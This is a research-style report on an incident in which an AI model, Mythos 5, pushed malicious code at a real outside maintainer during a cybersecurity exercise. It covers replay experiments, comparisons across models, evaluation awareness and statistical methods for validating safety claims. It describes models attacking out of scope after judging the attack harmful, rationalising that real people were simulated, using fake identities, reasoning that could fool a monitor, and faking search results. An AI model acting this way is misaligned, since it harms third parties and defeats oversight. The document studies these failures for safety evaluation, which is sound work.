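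The researchers had Mythos 5 resume its task from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. They resumed the task 25 times with no clarifications and 25 times with each even number of clarifications from 2 to 16, for a total of 225 runs. Separately, starting from each version of the summary, they asked Mythos 5 directly whether the attack was within the scope of the task and whether it would harm a real person.

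Once given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

The researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack. The model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the drop from 25 runs to 3 is far too large to be due to chance. The explicit prohibition changed the model's behavior much more than information about harm did.

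The replay was not a neutral test of what Mythos 5 would choose to do. The attack was already under way when the run resumed, and the summary still listed further steps. An operator would also normally put a prohibition in the main instructions, where a model might give it more weight. "Continuing" included preparing an attack, so the model did not submit code in every run counted as continuing.

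Six of the seven models in the main comparison attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. They were Mythos 5, its successor Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack at all. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear conflict between their answers and their actions.

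### Explanations for the conflict

One possibility is that models don't reason about harm until a direct question prompts them to. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of attacking runs in the replays included reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Sun and colleagues saw something similar in coding agents, which rarely mentioned a flaw in their final message but often identified it when asked to review the code.

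Many attacks followed explicit reasoning about harm, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. In a further test with new scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found such reasoning in 40% of attacking runs for Mythos 5, the lowest share, and 99% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest. Models then often decided that the side effects were acceptable, or treated a routine message to carry on as permission.

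Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching conclusions because they allowed it to finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence the project's file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the exercise called for the attack.

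Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability probably isn't the cause. The researchers also stress that every bad argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and most bad arguments would therefore favour that false conclusion, whatever had motivated the model.

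Asking Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of the attack gives better evidence. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the summary contained all 16 clarifications. The researchers used Opus 5 to assess the new information in each run. It judged that the information pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and towards a link in only 1. An assessment by another Claude model isn't conclusive, but Mythos 5 doesn't seem to have learned anything that justified the change in its answers.

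The institute's researchers also suggest that safety training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this because they didn't have access to the training data.

Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The fake identities certainly deceived the people who encountered them, or were meant to. It is harder to determine whether Mythos 5 also deceived anyone about its own beliefs. A model is lying if it calls a target simulated while knowing it is real, but it may be reporting its belief accurately if it has reasoned its way to that convenient conclusion.

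Anthropic had already examined four other incidents in which its models acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Mistaking real systems for simulated ones was more understandable in these cases. But Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same bias in Mythos 5's reasoning. In one incident, the bias would probably also have misled Anthropic's automated monitor, because the reasoning made the actions look legitimate.

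### How often other models attack

To find out whether the July attack was a freak event, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and gave the agent a clear target. The researchers recorded how often agents tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside that target.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
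|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

A low rate of attempted attacks doesn't always mean restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason it gave for stopping was that an attack would be impractical. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 gave similar reasons when they stopped. The other five models, including GPT-6 Astra, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of reasoning space in 153 of its 200 runs.

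Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never reached this stage in the new scenarios, but in the replays they often continued an attack. The replays used a broader definition of attacking, which explains some of the difference. A model may also be more likely to continue an attack it finds in its own notes than to start one. If so, its record on fresh tasks could mislead readers about what it will do when it takes over work in progress.

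Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognised the tests. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think their data can show which explanation is right, because the newer models also suspected more often that the scenarios were a test of their behaviour.

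### Judging harm and predicting one's own conduct

"This attack would harm a real person" is a judgement about an action, while "I would not carry out this attack" is a prediction about oneself. People routinely say that an action is harmful and then do it. A driver who says that speeding is dangerous has not promised to keep to the limit, and may know that they will break it.

The institute asked Mythos 5 only about the maintainer, the scope of the exercise and the likely harm, not how likely it was to continue. The replays therefore show that a correct judgement of harm didn't stop the model from acting, but not that it would have predicted its own conduct wrongly. If it had answered "this is harmful, and I would probably continue", its prediction would have been right. Nobody collected a probability to compare with the 25 runs, so the replays can't be used to calculate an overconfidence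 gap or a Brier score.

Other models' actions have also differed from their judgements. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found that some models altered to comply with harmful requests still judged that a safe assistant should refuse them.

Gondil collected both kinds of statement, and the results suggest that models may confuse them. The harm rating a model gave a request was the best predictor of whether it would misjudge its own response, though the correlation was modest (0.27). Most errors at level 4 were refusals that the model predicted and then didn't make. A model that inferred "I would refuse" from "this is harmful" would make this kind of error. Its answer would describe how it thinks an assistant should behave, and would be unreliable when its own behavior differed from that.

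## Checking a stated confidence with behavioural tests

Suppose a company's coding agent gives every program a probability of being safe. The company could take seven steps to check how far to trust those probabilities.

1. Define the unsafe event and the unit of counting before testing starts. The event might be "at least one attack in the test set succeeds". The definition can change the result considerably, as it did when Gondil stopped counting partial refusals. The unit matters too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, suggest counting failures per demand for an emergency shutdown system, which rarely has to act, and failures over time for a system that constantly controls something dangerous.
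2. Record the confidence before anyone knows the result, and word the question to match the event. Siddiq and colleagues recommend asking separately whether code works and whether it is secure, because a single answer mixes two kinds of doubt.
3. If the model is predicting its own conduct, run the task in a fresh conversation. A model that can see its earlier "I would refuse" may refuse merely to be consistent.
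4. Score the result with a test that ignores the model's opinion, and hide the stated confidence from whoever does the scoring.
5. Report failures at each confidence level, and separately for easier and harder tasks. Otherwise a change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in calibration.
6. Examine a random sample of high-confidence outputs more closely than the routine tests do, since people are likely to accept these outputs unread.
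7. Repeat the exercise after any change of model, tools or kind of task. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a system.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the company tests a batch of highly rated programs and every one is safe. If each program independently has a probability p of being unsafe, the chance of n safe programs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

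(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So 300 clean trials support a claim that at most about 1% of such programs are unsafe. The last column of the table assumes a million uses a day and a system that fails at the maximum claimed rate.

| Claimed safety | Clean trials needed | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 10,000 |
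| 99.9% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 10 |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4,700 trials to support 99.9%. All the trials must also use outputs that the agent rated at that confidence level. If the agent rates one program in ten as 99.9% safe, the company has to collect 30,000 programs to get 3,000 with that rating.

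A short series of tests without a failure is weak evidence of safety, because fairly unsafe systems often pass that many tests. A system that fails an average of once in 200 tests has a 22% chance of passing 300 in a row.

Measuring a low failure rate takes far more trials than showing that it is below some bound. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs.

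### Older limits from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Critical systems on civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to demonstrate this level of reliability by testing. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average if testers ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

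Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the testing enough. One program that Butler and Finelli discuss failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent errors first, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

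They also give a formula for how much a clean record says about the future. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer has no other information about it, then

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one, and a 95% chance of running for another 53.

An observer with other good evidence can claim more, but the claim then depends mostly on that evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million. The observer can conclude this only if they essentially believed it before the test. A developer's good record helps, though less than one might expect. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and nothing else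 is known about it, the chance that the eleventh succeeds is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%.

Testers can run inputs through AI models faster than through aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. A system that gets one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, could meet their standard after 1.3 years. Similarly, a company can run thousands of copies of a coding agent at once. But the tester also has to decide whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than producing it. For AI-written code, building good attack tests probably takes longer than generating the code.

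### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Scoring a trial only as a pass or a fail yields very little information. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 extract more, usually by estimating how close each trial came to failing.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that produces a refusal today may have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions. They estimate this probability for every query in a test set and look at how it rises among the riskiest ones. For a query with probability p, they calculate a score

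ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ increases. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. It tested versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now old. Most of its experiments used the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is quicker to compute than the share of complete answers that are harmful. The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it can't anticipate a new kind of attack.

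Repeating a query can reveal harmful behaviour that a single answer misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to small open models. When they took one answer per request from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

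Generating 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to make an unsafe version, collected answers from that version and corrected for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, it counts as one thousandth of an answer. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The technique requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change a request's probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the probability for another.

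*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's replies. The method finds the prompts that produce the most extreme replies, generates similar prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme replies, and continues in stages. If a tenth of prompts pass each of three stages, the behaviour at the end has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The researchers got estimates from as few as 200 runs, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as open models. But in those two they measured excessively long output, and a mathematical procedure generated the prompts. They say the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

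In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it instead. An automated grader measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and the researchers used those rates as their forecast. After release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

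Forecast and actual rates for three releases were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time. On average, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

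Very rare failures are harder to detect. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 90% chance of missing it. For now, developers can use forecasts of this kind to estimate which failures to expect and how often, but a tenfold error in the estimated rate is the difference between 99.9% and 99.99% safety.

### When a clean result means less than it seems

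The 3/n bound covers only failures that the scoring detects. If the tests catch half of all unsafe programs, 300 clean trials support a bound of 2% rather than 1%. Nobody knows what share of vulnerabilities a set of attack tests catches, because the missed ones are unknown. Automated grading of conduct can also miss failures. Williams and colleagues used a grader that often relied on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and they warn that future models may reason less openly.

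The bound also assumes independent trials. Suppose an evaluator gets 300 clean results by running 15 tasks 20 times each. If each task has the same outcome every time, the evaluator has only 15 independent results, and the upper bound is 18%. According to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), independence is a reasonable assumption when the system and its surroundings reset between tasks. The assumption fails for agents because memory and tools make later tasks depend on earlier ones.

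Failures can also cluster on particular inputs. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that 82% of one small OpenAI model's failures on one problem involved the fraction 2/7. An evaluator whose test set left out that fraction would have measured roughly a fifth of the true failure rate. An evaluator who knows which inputs cause more failures can estimate the rate with fewer runs by testing those inputs more often and correcting for the oversampling. In one case, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer runs than with random testing.

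Test tasks also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, the average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI's older tests, which consist of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, predicted the direction of large changes correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation on the same categories.

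Many evaluators use models as judges, which introduces its own bias. Kaddour and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models recognise and favour their own writing, but the model reviewers in their study also overrated other models' patches. Ordinary reviewers gave failed patches at least a 70% chance of being correct in 72% of cases. Among reviewers told to look for bugs, the figure was 45%.

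Agreement among several models is not very reassuring either. Before work began, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for bugs, the three reviewers agreed on 44% of tasks and were right about 38% of those. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem in programs that separate teams wrote for the same purpose. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

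### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of trials and still be unsafe in use. Estimates of how often models recognise tests depend heavily on the method used. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% of cases to 2.3%, so counting only those would have suggested that the newer model recognised tests less often.

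Most conventional tests are easy to spot. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly pointed to obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

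Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested while working. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% of samples from one group and 26.8% from the other, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In the simulated ChatGPT conversations, all the measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their real-world values. This strongly supports building tests from real use.

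The newest figures come from *SayDo* (2026), a November benchmark of how safely models behave in conversation and when controlling robots. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes with hazardous tasks and 6% of episodes in which they controlled a robot step by step. Most cases of apparent suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it appeared to suspect a test and 39% of the others.

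That difference doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more careful, because an obviously dangerous task could prompt both suspicion and caution. Suspicion can also make a model less careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" response to the test, then decided that pouring was probably the expected response, and poured.

Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested have given mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which explicit awareness had little effect on how open models behaved in benchmarks, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. In a third, models trained on documents describing how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning a test.

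*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that a model may think it is facing a test of its abilities or a test of its safety. The overall rate of test recognition can change while suspicion of a safety test stays the same. Evaluators should therefore record which kind of test the model suspects, and report results separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion. Even in runs without such signs, the model may have recognised the test without writing anything about it. This problem is central to the dispute over whether Anthropic's newer models really improved after the July 2026 incident.

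### Correcting the scores

If past results show that a model's ratings are too high, the company can adjust them. One common method, Platt scaling, converts a stated probability p into a corrected one, q:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + b)), where x = ln(p / (1 − p))

The company chooses a and b so that q fits the past results as closely as possible. Another method, isotonic regression, replaces ratings with observed success rates but never reverses the order of the ratings.

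Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling to reduce GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE to 0.01. They don't say whether they fitted the correction and measured the error on the same tasks, which would make the correction look better than it is. If a is positive, the correction doesn't change the ranking of the outputs, so the model's AUROC for these reviews stays at 0.58. That is only slightly better than chance, so most of the corrected ratings must lie fairly close to the model's success rate of 35%.

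Siddiq and colleagues split the tasks in half so that they would not test their correction on the data that produced it. Splitting the programs at random could have put near-copies in both halves, because the same model wrote 120 programs for each task.

A correction also needs many results at each level of stated confidence. If 30 of 50 programs rated 0.9 turn out safe, the natural correction is to 0.6, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.72.

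Even a correction fitted to thousands of results can fail when the tasks change. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence was 0.46 too high on Siddiq and colleagues' small tasks. Subtracting 0.46 from its average confidence of 0.86 in whole repositories would give 0.40, but only 16.4% of those patches were secure. A more refined formula that used only the stated confidence would have the same problem, because a rating of 0.86 meant something different in each setting.

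An old correction can also be too low. If a new model is right 85% of the time when it states 0.9, correcting that to 0.6 will send many good programs to review. The company can detect large shifts quickly by checking fresh results. Among 50 patches with a corrected rating of 0.40, it would expect about 20 to be secure but would find about eight.

### Deciding what to review

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, but they can use even badly scaled confidence ratings to decide where to look first, as long as the ratings tend to be lower for faulty work than for sound work. Siddiq and colleagues recommend using a model's confidence this way, but not for deciding whether to deploy code.

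Suppose the company's agent writes 10,000 programs a week, 500 of them unsafe, and reviewers can check 1,000. They could choose programs at random or take the 1,000 with the lowest stated confidence. The table shows the results if reviewers recognise every unsafe program they see.

| Stated confidence | Programs | Unsafe | Found by random review | Found by reviewing the least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
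| Below 0.7 | 1,000 | 250 | 25 | 250 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 3,000 | 150 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 6,000 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 250 |

Reviewing the programs with the lowest confidence ratings finds five times as many unsafe ones for the same amount of work. But it misses all 250 unsafe programs rated 0.7 or higher, including the 100 that users have most reason to trust.

The example is also optimistic in giving the ratings an AUROC of about 0.77. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested scored between 0.51 and 0.64, both before starting the work and when reviewing it. The gain from using ratings to choose what to review can be small. For GPT-5.2's predictions of its own refusals, reviewing the 117 made without top confidence would catch about 20 of the 100 errors, compared with 13 if the 117 were chosen at random.

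Combining forecasts may improve how tasks are ordered. Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of two forecasts for each task, one made before the work and one from the later review. This gave the best AUROC of any method they tried before or after the work for GPT-5.2-Codex (0.68) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.65), though it didn't help with Gemini 3 Pro. It also made the forecasts more overconfident, but that doesn't matter for ordering a queue. With only 100 tasks, these gains could be due to chance.

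The company can split its reviews to keep most of the benefit of checking low-confidence programs while also looking for unsafe programs with high ratings. If reviewers check 700 of the programs with the lowest stated confidence and 300 random ones rated above 0.9, they will find about 175 unsafe programs in the first group and five in the second. That is 70 fewer than they would find by checking only the lowest-rated programs, but it gives them an estimate of how often highly rated programs fail. They could then audit highly rated programs less often, as long as the model, tools and tasks stay the same.

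The five confident failures may also help the company find many more. Suppose all 100 unsafe programs rated above 0.9 share one flaw that the agent doesn't detect, such as omitting the "state" value, as every developer in Mousavi's study did in the Gmail task. Reviewers who checked only the programs with the lowest ratings would never find it. The random audit would probably turn up several examples in the first week, and one is enough for the company to write an automated check for the rest.
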